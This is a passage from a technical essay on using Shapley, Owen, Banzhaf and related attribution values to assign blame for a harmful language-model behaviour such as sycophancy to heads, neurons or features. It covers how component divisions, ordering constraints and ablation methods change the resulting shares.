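Treating the layer's heads as separate components can change A's share, even though the model and A stay the same. If two heads in the layer can each produce the behaviour alone, the game has three interchangeable components, and A's share falls to 1/3. If the layer produces the behaviour only when both heads, B₁ and B₂, are on, the game is v = A + B₁B₂ − AB₁B₂. Dividing each dividend equally among its members gives A a share of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each head 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

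Finer divisions change A's share even more. With k copies of B, A gets the credit only when it comes first, so its share is 1/(k + 1). With B split into k pieces that all have to be on, A misses the credit only when every piece comes before it, so its share is k/(k + 1). The network's structure limits which divisions are possible, since an analyst can't create a second sufficient head. But pieces that depend on each other are easy to find. For example, a head's query is of little use without its key, and *Circuit Fingerprints* treats the two as separate components.

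Merging two components i and j can change their total Shapley value only if some set containing both and at least one other component has a non-zero dividend. In a set of t components that contains both, i and j together receive 2/t of the dividend before the merger. Afterwards the set has t − 1 members, so the merged component receives 1/(t − 1). Both shares are the whole dividend when t = 2, but they are 2/3 and 1/2 when t = 3. Sets that contain only one of the two contribute the same amount as before. In the example, the set {A, B₁, B₂} has dividend 1 when the heads are copies and −1 when neither works without the other. Merging the heads therefore lowers their total by 1/6 when they are copies and raises it by 1/6 when they need each other.

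Economists have studied merging and splitting players as a kind of cheating. *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012) collects results on which rules players can manipulate this way. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues were motivated by data markets, where a seller might offer the same data under several identities. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), they assume diminishing returns, meaning that a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. They prove that a player then never lowers its total Shapley value by adding a copy of itself. When players join in random order, only the first copy adds anything, and the first of two copies tends to join earlier than a single player would, when the coalition is smaller and there is more to add. In their three-player example, a player adds 3 on average when it joins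 nobody, 2 when it joins one other and 1 when it joins both. Adding a copy raises its total Shapley value from 2 to 7/3.

Networks don't always have diminishing returns. In the toy model, C adds nothing on its own but adds 1 once A is on. Adding the copy D therefore has the opposite effect. C's share was 2/3 before D was added, and C and D together get only 1/2.

Leaving components out of the game also changes the shares. If B stays on throughout and only A and C are players, A's share drops from 1/6 to 0 and C's rises from 2/3 to 1. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scored all 1,024 coalitions of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small on a task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The known circuit for this task has roughly 15 heads, so some were left out of the game, and any of those can compensate when a head in the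 game is removed, as B does for A. Anyone quoting shares from such a study needs to know which heads weren't players.

People can also choose how to divide a network into components so that the resulting shares suit their interests. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem with input features, using SHAP, a popular tool that computes their Shapley values. They held an income classifier fixed and replaced one person's exact age with an age range. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In other tests, merging two racial categories into one reduced the importance of race to nearly 0. These changes alter the information in a feature as well as the boundaries between features, so they aren't pure cases of merging players. But a lender could use them to play down age without changing the classifier,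 and a developer who chooses the components after seeing the shares could influence the attribution in a similar way.

### Heads, neurons and learned features

The main ways to divide a language model into components are by attention heads, neurons or sparse features. The architecture defines the heads and neurons, so two analysts who choose heads will at least have the same list. Heads are few enough to make small games feasible, but one head can do several jobs, and its Shapley value combines the effects of all of them. Neurons are finer but have the same problem. A neuron's Shapley value for sycophancy could come from a pattern that uses the neuron but has nothing to do with agreeing with users.

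An analyst can divide a layer into sparse features instead of neurons. This involves training a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature that the analyst can switch off separately, and ideally it stands for one idea, such as "the user has stated an opinion". But a feature usually spreads over many neurons, and a neuron takes part in many features. Going from neurons to features therefore neither merges nor splits the original components, and no general formula converts the Shapley values of one set into those of the other.

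The dictionary also depends partly on the analyst's choices. The analyst sets its size, and a larger dictionary may split a feature into several narrower ones, with the effects on shares just described. Retraining the second network may produce different features, not just the same ones in a different order, so anonymity doesn't guarantee matching shares. The features also reproduce the layer's activity only approximately. If the remainder is left on in every coalition, its contribution isn't divided among the components. If it is treated as a separate component, it may get a large share that nobody can interpret.

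None of these ways of dividing the network is right for every purpose. An engineer who can disable heads but not features should compute shares for heads, because the engineer can act on those. If the goal is to explain what the model is computing, features may be worth the extra work. In both cases, the analyst should choose how to divide the network before looking at the shares.

Once every coalition has been scored, testing a coarser division of the network requires no new experiments. The ten heads in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* fall into five roles, such as copying a name to the output and detecting a repeated word. A game with the five roles as players has 32 coalitions, all of them among the 1,024 already scored. Large differences between a role's share in that game and the summed shares of its heads would show that the result depends heavily on how the network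 was divided. Splitting the heads into finer parts would require new experiments.

### The Owen value

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, uses what an analyst already knows about which components belong together. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide, 2024) describes how to calculate it in two stages.

1. Treat each group as a single component and compute the groups' Shapley values.
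2. To divide a group's share, take each set S of its members, let S stand in for the group while the other groups stay whole, and compute S's Shapley value against them. These numbers are the scores of a new game among the members of the group. The Shapley values in that game are the Owen values.

The result equals the average over only those orders in which each group's members appear consecutively. If every group has one member, it is the ordinary Shapley value.

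With B₁ and B₂ in one group and A alone in another, each group gets 1/2 and each head gets 1/4. This holds whether the heads are copies or work only together, so A's share no longer depends on how finely the analyst cuts B. In general, the members' shares add up to what the group gets in the game among groups. Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide call this the quotient game property. They cite a theorem that the Owen value is the only extension of the Shapley value to groups that has both this property and balanced contributions. Balanced contributions means that if one of two members left the group to stand alone, the other's share would change by the same amount whichever one left.

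*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses the quotient game property to explain predictions about sequences of events, so the Owen values of an event's features add up to the event's Shapley value. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the method to several nested levels, from large regions of an image down to pixels. The same scheme would suit a transformer, with heads nested inside layers, and queries and keys inside heads.

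Grouping components also reduces the number of coalitions to score. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, coalitions of heads. With layers as groups, computing the Owen values of one layer's heads requires scoring only the 2¹¹ combinations of the other layers with each of the 2¹² sets of heads within the layer, about 8 million in total. All twelve layers require about 100 million. That is still far too many for most studies, but it leaves far fewer coalitions to sample from.

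In exchange, the analyst has to defend the groups, and the toy model shows how much depends on them.

| Groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A with B, C alone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A with C, B alone | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

In the last row, B is interchangeable with A in every coalition but still gets a value of zero. The grouping allows only orders that keep A and C together, so B comes either before both, when it has no effect alone, or after both, when they already produce the full effect. The Owen value guarantees equal treatment only for members of the same group. Anonymity still holds if the renaming also applies to the groups. The last grouping would be a bad mistake in a safety analysis, because it assigns zero to a component that can produce the harm with C whenever A is off.

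If components are grouped by layer, at least nobody can adjust the groups to suit a result. Grouping by function may fit the behaviour better, but an analyst has to find the groups first. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) looks for them automatically, treating the neurons in an MLP layer as players that prefer some partners to others. It measures these preferences by the correlation between neurons' outputs or by the effect of ablating them in pairs, then searches for stable groups. Most groups disappear or split from one layer to the next, so an analyst would have to define groups separately for each layer. The method also puts each neuron in exactly one group, which doesn't suit neurons that have several functions.

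### Merging under the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, the plain average of a component's marginal contributions over all coalitions, has a merging property that the Shapley value lacks: if two components become one, the new component's value is the sum of the old two. To see why, fix any coalition S of the other components. Half of the time j is off when i joins, and half of the time it is on, so i adds on average

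½[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

Exchanging i and j gives the corresponding expression for j. Adding the two expressions cancels the terms v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}) and leaves v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), which is what the merged component adds to S. Averaging over all S completes the proof.

Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used a weaker form of this merging property as an axiom, requiring only that a merged pair get at least the sum of its members' values. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, shows that this inequality is already an equality for any rule that adds up across games. The Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies the equality and gives a component that adds the same amount to every coalition exactly that amount. Symmetry isn't a separate condition because, as Casajus proves, the merging property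 implies anonymity. The Shapley value is guaranteed to preserve the total only when all components merge into one.

Here are the values for the game in which A or B is enough, with B's pieces grouped for the Owen value:

| How the analyst cuts B | Shapley: A, B's total | Owen: A, B's total | Banzhaf: A, B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one component | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| two heads, either sufficient | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |
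| two heads, both necessary | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/2 |

B's Banzhaf total stays at 1/2, as it should, but A's value varies more than under the Shapley value. If either head in B is sufficient on its own, A matters only when both are off, which is the case in a quarter of the coalitions. If B needs both heads, A matters unless both are on, so it matters in three quarters of the coalitions.

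The guarantee also covers only two components at a time. If B consists of three heads and any one of them is enough, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, and their total is 3/8 instead of 1/2. Merging two of them preserves the sum of those two at 1/4, but it raises the remaining head's value from 1/8 to 1/4, because only one other component of B, rather than two, must now be off for that head to make a difference. Han and colleagues find the same pattern under diminishing returns, where one copy leaves a player's Banzhaf total unchanged and further copies reduce it. An analyst can therefore report the joint Banzhaf value of two heads without deciding whether they are one component, but can't do the same for any other head that interacts with both.

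## Whether the symmetry axiom fits components with different roles

In the three-component example, A and B detect the user's mistaken opinion, and C turns it into an answer. These are different jobs, and C does its job later in the computation. One could object that a rule built on symmetry has no place here:

1. The components of a network sit in different layers and do different jobs.
2. The symmetry axiom treats the components alike.
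3. A rule that treats components alike when they do different jobs misdescribes them.
4. Shapley values therefore misdescribe the components of a network.

The first premise is true, but the second holds only in a narrow sense. The usual form of the axiom, equal treatment, applies only to components that make the same difference to every coalition, as A and B do. C doesn't match them, and its share is four times as large as either of theirs. In a real model, scores are rarely exactly equal, so there may be no matching pair, in which case the axiom doesn't directly apply.

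Two components that do the same job can also fail to qualify as symmetric. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. Suppose both are 2 in this case, but the first input is 2 in 90% of the data and the second in only 50%. If dropping an input means replacing it with its average, the first becomes 1.9 and the second 1.5. Their shares are therefore 0.1 and 0.5, although the formula X₁ + X₂ treats them alike. Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since the input further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual. Two heads with the same job could differ in the same way under mean ablation if one of them is active on nearly every prompt.

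### Equal splits behind unequal shares

This reply underrates the symmetry axiom, which affects every share even in a game where no two components are interchangeable. The uniqueness proof uses linearity to break the game into one simple game for each dividend, then applies symmetry within each simple game. In the three-component example, A and C are not interchangeable, but the proof still divides the dividend of {A, C} equally between them. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces this description of the Shapley value, as an equal division of every dividend among the members of its set, to the economist John Harsanyi.

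A two-component chain is the smallest case that tests whether a difference in roles matters. Component A reads the user's opinion, component B turns A's output into the harmful answer, and the harm occurs only when both are present. The scores are v(∅) = v({A}) = v({B}) = 0 and v({A, B}) = 1. The only nonzero dividend is that of {A, B}, and it is split equally, so each component gets 1/2 even though A supplies the content and B acts on it.

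The four scores would be exactly the same if A and B instead ran side by side in one layer and a later part of the model, which always stays on, needed both of their outputs. A rule that takes only the scores as input has to return the same shares for both networks, so it can't reflect which component feeds which, even if it rejects symmetry. The analyst has to supply that information from outside the game.

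Giving each component a share of 1/2 is defensible as a statement about effects. Neither component produces any of the harm alone, and ablating either one ends it. An engineer choosing which to ablate has no reason in this game to prefer one to the other, though the side effects on other behaviour, which this game leaves out, may well differ. The equal shares would be wrong as a statement about roles, because the experiment did not measure whether A does half the work. The third premise of the objection is therefore true only if the shares are read as describing the components' roles.

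Still, the experiment doesn't establish the equal split either. It shows that each component has an effect of 1 when the other is on and 0 when it is off, which is as compatible with shares of 1/3 and 2/3 as with 1/2 and 1/2. Efficiency requires the total to be divided between A and B, and symmetry makes the shares equal because the scores don't distinguish the two components. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on symmetry can report the dividend undivided, by stating that the harm appears only when A and B are both on and that its size is 1.

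Roles affect the shares when they change behaviour. If B sometimes gives the harmful answer without A, so that v({B}) is 0.3 instead of 0, then A adds 0 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. A's share falls to 0.35 and B's rises to 0.65.

### What is left without symmetry

Suppose an analyst drops the axiom but keeps efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the set of possible rules. As Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, recount, Weber showed that the three axioms together with monotonicity leave the random-order values. Monotonicity means that if switching on more components never lowers the score, no component gets a negative share. A random-order value gives each order π a fixed weight p(π). The weights can't be negative and must add up to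 1. Then

φᵢ(v) = Σ p(π) × [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orders π,

where P is the set of components that come before i in π. With equal weights, this is the Shapley value.

Without monotonicity, a rule can be linear and efficient and give null players nothing, yet not be an average over orders. For example, a rule could give each component its own single dividend, plus twice the dividend of {A, B} to A and the negative of that dividend to B. In the chain, this rule assigns 2 to A and −1 to B. No average over orders can give B a negative value, because neither component ever lowers the score.

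In the three-component example, an analyst using random-order values can produce any non-negative shares that add up to 1, including shares that give C all of the blame or none of it, by choosing the weights on the orders. This is because a single component makes the whole difference in each order, and each of the three does so in at least one order. Anyone who gives up symmetry therefore needs some other reason for the weights, and that reason will largely determine the result.

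One family of rules attaches the weights to components. Dehez notes that in 1953 Shapley considered treating symmetric players differently. In a weighted Shapley value, each component has a positive weight, and the members of a set divide its dividend in proportion to their weights. With weights of 1 for A and 3 for B, the chain gives 1/4 and 3/4. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe the same rule in terms of orders. The analyst fills each order from the end, drawing a component for last place with probability proportional to its weight, then drawing the next-to-last from the remaining components in the same way, and so on. Whichever member of a set comes last receives the set's whole dividend, so a heavier component receives it more often.

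A heavier component doesn't always get a larger share, though, because some dividends are negative. In the three-component example, give B and C a weight of 1 and A a weight of a. A's share is then

a/(a + 1) − a/(a + 2) = a/((a + 1)(a + 2)).

A's share is 1/6 when its weight a is 1 or 2, and about 0.08 when a = 10. It approaches 0 as a becomes very large or very small. An analyst who gave a head a large weight to reflect suspicion of it could therefore reduce its share.

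It is also unclear how to choose weights for a network's components. In data markets, weights can reflect trust or legal risk. For components, size is perhaps the best candidate. If B in the chain is a layer with three heads, all of them indispensable, then weights of 1 and 3 give B 3/4, the same total its heads would get as separate components. But the totals match only because all three heads are indispensable, and an analyst would have to look inside the layer to know that.

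### Precedence constraints and the problem of copies

Other rules exclude some orders altogether. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) studies games in which some players must come before others. A player's value is its average marginal contribution over all permitted orders, equally weighted. A set's dividend goes to whichever member comes last, so a component receives none of it if another member of the set must come later.

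In machine learning, a common reason to restrict the orders is that data can be copied. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that symmetry rewards someone who copies data as much as the person who produced it. If the original must always come first, the copy gets credit only for what it adds to the original. In experiments by Lee, Liu and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, one data provider only duplicated other providers' data. The ordinary Shapley value gave this provider too much credit, while precedence constraints made its value negative.

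This argument doesn't carry over well to ablation. A copied data set keeps its value when the original is gone, which is why the scores don't distinguish the copy from the original. A head that copies its signal from another head loses that signal when the other is ablated. Suppose B in the three-component example only relays what A wrote, and C can also read A directly. With A off, B has nothing to relay, so {B, C} scores 0. Adding B when A is on changes nothing, because C already reads A directly. B is then a null player, and the Shapley values are 1/2 for A, 0 for B and 1/2 for C without any precedence constraint. If {B, C} produces the harm, B isn't just a copy of A, and a safety analyst should want to know about B whether or not A came first.

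### Changing the scores instead of the orders

The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, is the Shapley value of a game whose scores are adjusted for how the components are connected. The analyst draws a graph linking the components that can communicate. If a coalition splits into pieces with no links between them, its score becomes the sum of the pieces' scores.

Adding links between A and C and between B and C doesn't change the shares in the three-component example, because the only group this splits is {A, B}, which scores 0 anyway. The components of the chain also keep their shares of 1/2 each. One of the conditions that define the Myerson value is that cutting a link lowers the shares of the two components it joins by the same amount, so this also imposes a form of equal split. The links have no direction either, so they don't supply the direction that was missing from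 the chain's scores.

In a network, the graph can also distort the attribution, because the experiment has already shown whether a signal gets through. Suppose the analyst draws a line from A through B to C, but the residual stream carries A's output straight to C, and the harm needs only A and C. The measured game gives A, B and C shares of 1/2, 0 and 1/2. In the Myerson version, {A, C} scores 0 because the graph has no direct link between the two. The harm then appears to need all three components, so each gets 1/3, including B, although switching B on or off never changes the behaviour.

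Under permission values, another group of rules, a player can contribute only if the players above it in a hierarchy are present. Faigle and Kern compare their own value with one of these and find that the two are based on complementary interpretations of similar constraints and give fundamentally different results. For a chain, requiring A's permission before B can act would change nothing, because B already scores 0 when A is off.

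### Upstream components first or last

An analyst who knows which layers come first could use this to choose the orders in which components are switched on. The two obvious options are to switch on the upstream components first or last.

| Orders that count | A | B | C | Chain: A | Chain: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all, equally (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| upstream first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
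| upstream last | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If A and B must come before C, C completes the harm in both permitted orders. If C must come first, whichever of A and B comes next completes it.

Under ablation, putting the upstream components first obscures the origin of harm, although it sounds like a way of tracing harm back to it. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proves that when one group of players always comes first, its members get exactly their Shapley values in the game without the later groups. For the heads in the first layer, this means a model with every later component in the game ablated. A head could still get credit for anything it writes that the output reads directly, but it gets none for what it contributes through those later components, which is often its main function.

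Neither extreme works well for a safety analysis. Putting upstream components first gives the same shares as single ablation, with A and B at zero even though removing them together ends the harm. Putting upstream components last gives C zero, even though removing C alone ends the harm. The Shapley value avoids such zeros in any game where switching on a component never lowers the score, because it gives every order some weight, and a component that makes a difference to some coalition does so in at least one order. Weighted Shapley values with positive weights have the same advantage, but precedence constraints don't.

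A component in a later layer doesn't necessarily depend on one in an earlier layer. Suppose two heads in different layers can each produce the full harm alone, and neither takes input from the other. If the earlier head is added first, it gets a score of 1 and the later head gets 0. Reversing the order swaps the scores. Layer position would then decide which head an auditor holds responsible, even though both do the same thing independently.

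### Causal order in the data

The case for choosing the orders is better when explaining models by their inputs. Under the scoring rule that Frye, Rowat and Feige use in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), two input features meet the symmetry axiom's condition when they carry identical information about the model's prediction, whatever else one knows. Usually this happens because each feature determines the other. Frye and colleagues argue that if the first is also known to cause the second, one might want to give all the credit to the cause, which symmetry forbids. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), which covers how to compute asymmetric Shapley values, likewise motivates them by the difficulty of telling heavily correlated features apart.

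Their asymmetric Shapley values are random-order values under another name:

φᵢ(v) = Σ w(π) × [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orders π,

with weights w(π) that the user chooses. (They state that the three remaining axioms single out this family, and leave out the monotonicity condition.) To favour root causes, the user gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their known effects, and no weight to the others. To favour immediate causes, the user reverses the requirement. If the user knows nothing about causes, both reduce to the ordinary Shapley value.

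Their score for a coalition S of features, v(S), is the model's average output over data that match the case at hand on the features in S, and isn't based on ablation. Conditioning this way avoids impossible combinations, such as a never-married person whose relationship status is "husband", which can arise when an analyst fills in missing features independently.

Frye and colleagues tried this on census data. They trained a small neural network to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 85% of the time. They then required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which include education and marital status. Only one in 495 of the possible orders meets this requirement. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value, but its asymmetric value was the largest of all, at roughly 3% of the model's accuracy.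 They attribute this to sex predicting marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which come later in the order.

The result describes how much a person's sex would help to predict the model's output before anything else is known. It doesn't show that the network relies heavily on the input for sex. Both could matter to an auditor, but they call for different remedies, because deleting the input would address direct reliance on sex but not reliance through the other features.

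The shares also depend on the choice of graph. Lee, Liu and colleagues reran the census study with a more detailed set of precedence constraints, in which, for example, education comes before occupation. The shares changed noticeably, even though the scoring rule stayed the same. When they then altered one constraint at a time, most changes shifted the shares by less than 5%, but a few shifted them by much more. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would negate the benefits of their method. In a network, an analyst knows the order of the layers for certain, but not which components use the outputs of which others.

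A second experiment shows how choosing an order can help answer a clear question about fairness. Frye and colleagues made up two sets of college admissions data. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. For models trained on each set, ordinary Shapley values gave gender some credit in both cases, so they couldn't distinguish the two. Frye and colleagues then used asymmetric Shapley values, placing department before gender to measure what gender adds once the department is known. Gender's share vanished in the first case but not in the second.

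### Why the root of a chain gets everything or nothing

Frye and colleagues' preference for root causes and the upstream-first order under ablation are the same rule for weighting orders, but they treat the root of a chain in opposite ways because they use different scores. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing a value and imposing it with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. Someone who observes that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes also learns something about the season, and so about how much rain has fallen. Setting the sprinkler to ten minutes gives no information about the season, so it leads to a different prediction about the pavement.

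In the chain, suppose that half of the prompts contain a mistaken opinion. On those prompts, A outputs 1, B copies it, and the model gives the harmful answer. On the rest, A and B both output 0 and the answer is harmless. For a prompt with an opinion, the expected harm is 1/2 before any output is known. Once A's output is known to be 1, B's must also be 1, so the conditional score of {A} is already 1. With A first, A gets the whole increase of 1/2 and B gets 0. Ablation instead sets B's output to 0 whatever A does, so the score of {A} is 0 and, with A first, B gets the whole effect of 1.

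| Components in S | Conditional score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |

The conditional score makes A and B look redundant, since either one is enough to predict the answer. The ablation score makes them look complementary, since the answer requires both. The component added first therefore gets more credit than the second under the conditional score, but less under the ablation score.

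The analyst can also credit the root by intervening. They can run a prompt without any opinion, set A's output to 1, and let B respond as it normally would. The answer becomes harmful, so A scores 1 by itself. When A comes first, it gets all the credit, and this time the evidence is causal. But this is a different game, because the components outside the coalition keep running and respond to A instead of being ablated. Reweighting ablation scores cannot replace this experiment, so an analyst who wants to know where the harmful content enters should run it directly.

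### When the last component gets too much

Even with conditional scores, putting root causes first doesn't always favour them. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, measured a variable's contribution by how much of the variation in a target it explains. They give three cases in which the variable that comes second gets too much:

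- Two variables tell nothing about the target separately but determine it together. The second gets all the credit.
- The target is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², where X₁ and X₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first variable explains a quarter of the variation on its own, which leaves three quarters for the second, although the formula treats the two alike.
- The target is X₁ × X₂, with the same two variables. Knowing X₁ doesn't change the expected value of the product, because X₂ is as likely to be positive as negative. The second again gets everything.

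All of this holds whether or not one variable causes the other. If X₁ comes first because it is a root cause, the method assigns the blame to X₂ instead. Kelen and colleagues distinguish redundant information, where two variables together explain less than the sum of what each explains alone, from complex interactions, where they explain more. An order that puts causes first shifts credit towards them only in the redundant case. The chain under ablation is a complex interaction, as is any set of components that have no effect until all of them are on.

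Such interactions were easy to find in their data on violent crime in American communities. The percentage of people aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variation in crime, and the percentage of men who have never married explains 9.22%. Although the two are strongly correlated, together they explain 22.70%, more than the 16.80% their separate figures add up to. If the age variable comes second, it gets the remaining 13.48%, almost double what it explains by itself.

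Kelen and colleagues propose fitting a generalised additive model, which predicts the target from a sum of functions of one variable each. This excludes most complex interactions. In the crime example, the two variables then explain 10.83% together, and the age variable gets only 1.61% when it comes second. The restriction can reduce accuracy, but sometimes very little. On data from a mobile phone network, where experts supplied a causal graph of ten groups of variables, the shares with and without the restriction were mostly similar. Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values generally perform well, but aren't always reliable for finding root causes.

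Someone studying the components of a given model can't use this remedy. The harm requires both A and B, so no sum of one function of A and one function of B reproduces the chain. An additive substitute would model something else, because it would remove the interaction through which the network produces the behaviour.

### The model as the causal system

Janzing and colleagues defend ordinary Shapley values by arguing that the causal system being analysed is the program itself. A real person's features may cause one another, but the program's inputs don't, because anyone who runs it can set each input separately. Those inputs are the causes of the output. Janzing and colleagues therefore argue that an analyst should drop features by intervening, which means holding the remaining inputs fixed and drawing the dropped ones from their usual joint distribution, without adjusting that distribution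 to the fixed values.

Conditional and interventional Shapley values differ for a model that returns its first input and ignores the second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, if the two inputs are always equal in the data and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. With conditional scores, learning the second input alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so each input gets 1/4 even though the model never uses the second. With interventional scores, the analyst sets the second input without affecting the first, which leaves the expected output unchanged, so the second input gets 0 and the first gets 1/2.

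This doesn't contradict the null player axiom, because the axiom is about the scores, and the second input changes the conditional scores even though it never changes the output of f. Similarly, conditional scores would attribute part of the harm to a head that duplicates A's output, even if no other component reads its output and ablating it would change nothing.

Frye and colleagues accept that Janzing and colleagues are addressing a separate question, in which the causal system is the prediction process. They write that ordinary Shapley values suffice to explain that process. The method of Frye and colleagues is meant for causal structure in the data. An analysis of which components produce a harmful behaviour is about the prediction process, and ablation is an intervention on it. The argument of Janzing and colleagues about the choice of scores therefore also applies to components.

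The argument for weighting all orders equally applies less fully to network components than to a program's inputs, because inputs don't act on one another inside the program, while A does act on B inside the network. Ordinary Shapley values leave out the direction of that influence, but changing the orders is a poor way to include it. With ablation scores, putting A first gives A no credit for what it does through B, and putting A last gives B no credit for passing the signal on. It is better to keep the equal weights when calculating the shares and to report separately which component feeds which.

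An analyst who wants to give the direction some weight can at least show how much the shares depend on it. Lee, Tang and colleagues let the user penalise orders that violate a preference without excluding them. Each order's weight is proportional to exp(−βV), where V is the total strength of the preferences it violates and β sets the size of the penalty. If the chain has a single preference of strength 1, that A comes before B, then B's share is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). It rises from 1/2 at β = 0 to 0.73 at β = 1 and approaches 1 as β grows. They say that β reflects the evaluator's preference and that data cannot determine it, so they recommend reporting the whole range of values. This takes no further runs of the model if every coalition already has a score.

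## Measuring and estimating the values in a real model

The axioms determine each component's share only once every coalition has a score. To produce the scores, the analyst chooses what to put in place of an ablated component's output, which number measures the behaviour, and which prompts to run. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that researchers often leave such choices implicit, although their results depend on them. Each combination of choices defines a different game with its own Shapley values.

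### What replaces a component's output

The three most common replacements for a component's output are zero, its average over a set of reference prompts, and its output on another prompt drawn at random from that set (resampled ablation). A small example shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Two heads, A and B, each write a number into the stream, and the model gives the harmful answer when the numbers add up to more than 3.5. On the prompt under study, A writes 3 and B writes 2. Over the reference prompts, A writes 3 a third of the time and B writes 2 half of the time. Each writes 0 on the rest, so each averages 1.

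| Replacement | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| resampled, a separate prompt for each head | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| resampled, one prompt for both heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 | 1/4 |

Under mean ablation, B's average of 1 is enough to bring A's 3 over the threshold, so A gets all the credit. Under resampled ablation, the replacements sometimes cause the harm by themselves, so there is less credit to divide. The last row assumes that B is active on every reference prompt where A is active.

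Setting a component's output to zero is easy, but zero isn't a neutral value for most components. Later components may rely on the constant part of a head's output, so zeroing the head can disrupt them even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a cut-down model had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to perform well.

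*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampled ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. For sycophancy, the reference prompts must therefore include some in which the user doesn't state a mistaken opinion. Mean ablation can also create activations that never occur. In the example, it makes both heads write 1, which neither does on any prompt.

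Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend taking replacement outputs from a second prompt that differs in one respect. To study how a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome, they would use outputs from a prompt about the Louvre with the same language and type of question. For sycophancy, the second prompt could leave out the user's remark or have the user favour a different wrong option. A head that registers only that the user has an opinion could get a nonzero Shapley value if the remark is left out, but it would get zero if the user favours a different wrong option.

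Ablation can also do more than remove information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion from spoofing, in which the replacement output misleads later components about the input or puts them in a state that never arose in training. They propose replacing the output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the intact model's. On GPT-2 Small, in a task of identifying which of two people receives something, their method changed the predictions for the median component only 11% as much as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampled ablation. They attribute all the extra change under the other methods to spoofing, because their constant also reveals nothing about the input.

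Optimal ablation can fail to remove the harm being studied. If the model gives the harmful answer on every prompt in the study, the constants that best preserve its predictions also produce that answer. In the example, constants of 3 and 2 would keep the answer harmful with both heads ablated, and both shares would be 0. Li and Janson also note that the best constants depend on which other components are ablated, and that finding them for every candidate set is intractable.

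The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated whole circuits, which are small sets of components that a method picks out as responsible for a task. They measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks in five language models, using zero ablation and then mean ablation. The losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of single neurons, depending on how they had selected the circuit. This is reassuring for studies that remove one circuit from an otherwise intact model, but it is weaker evidence about Shapley values, which also depend on coalitions with most of the model off, where the replacements may matter much more.

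### Which number measures the behaviour

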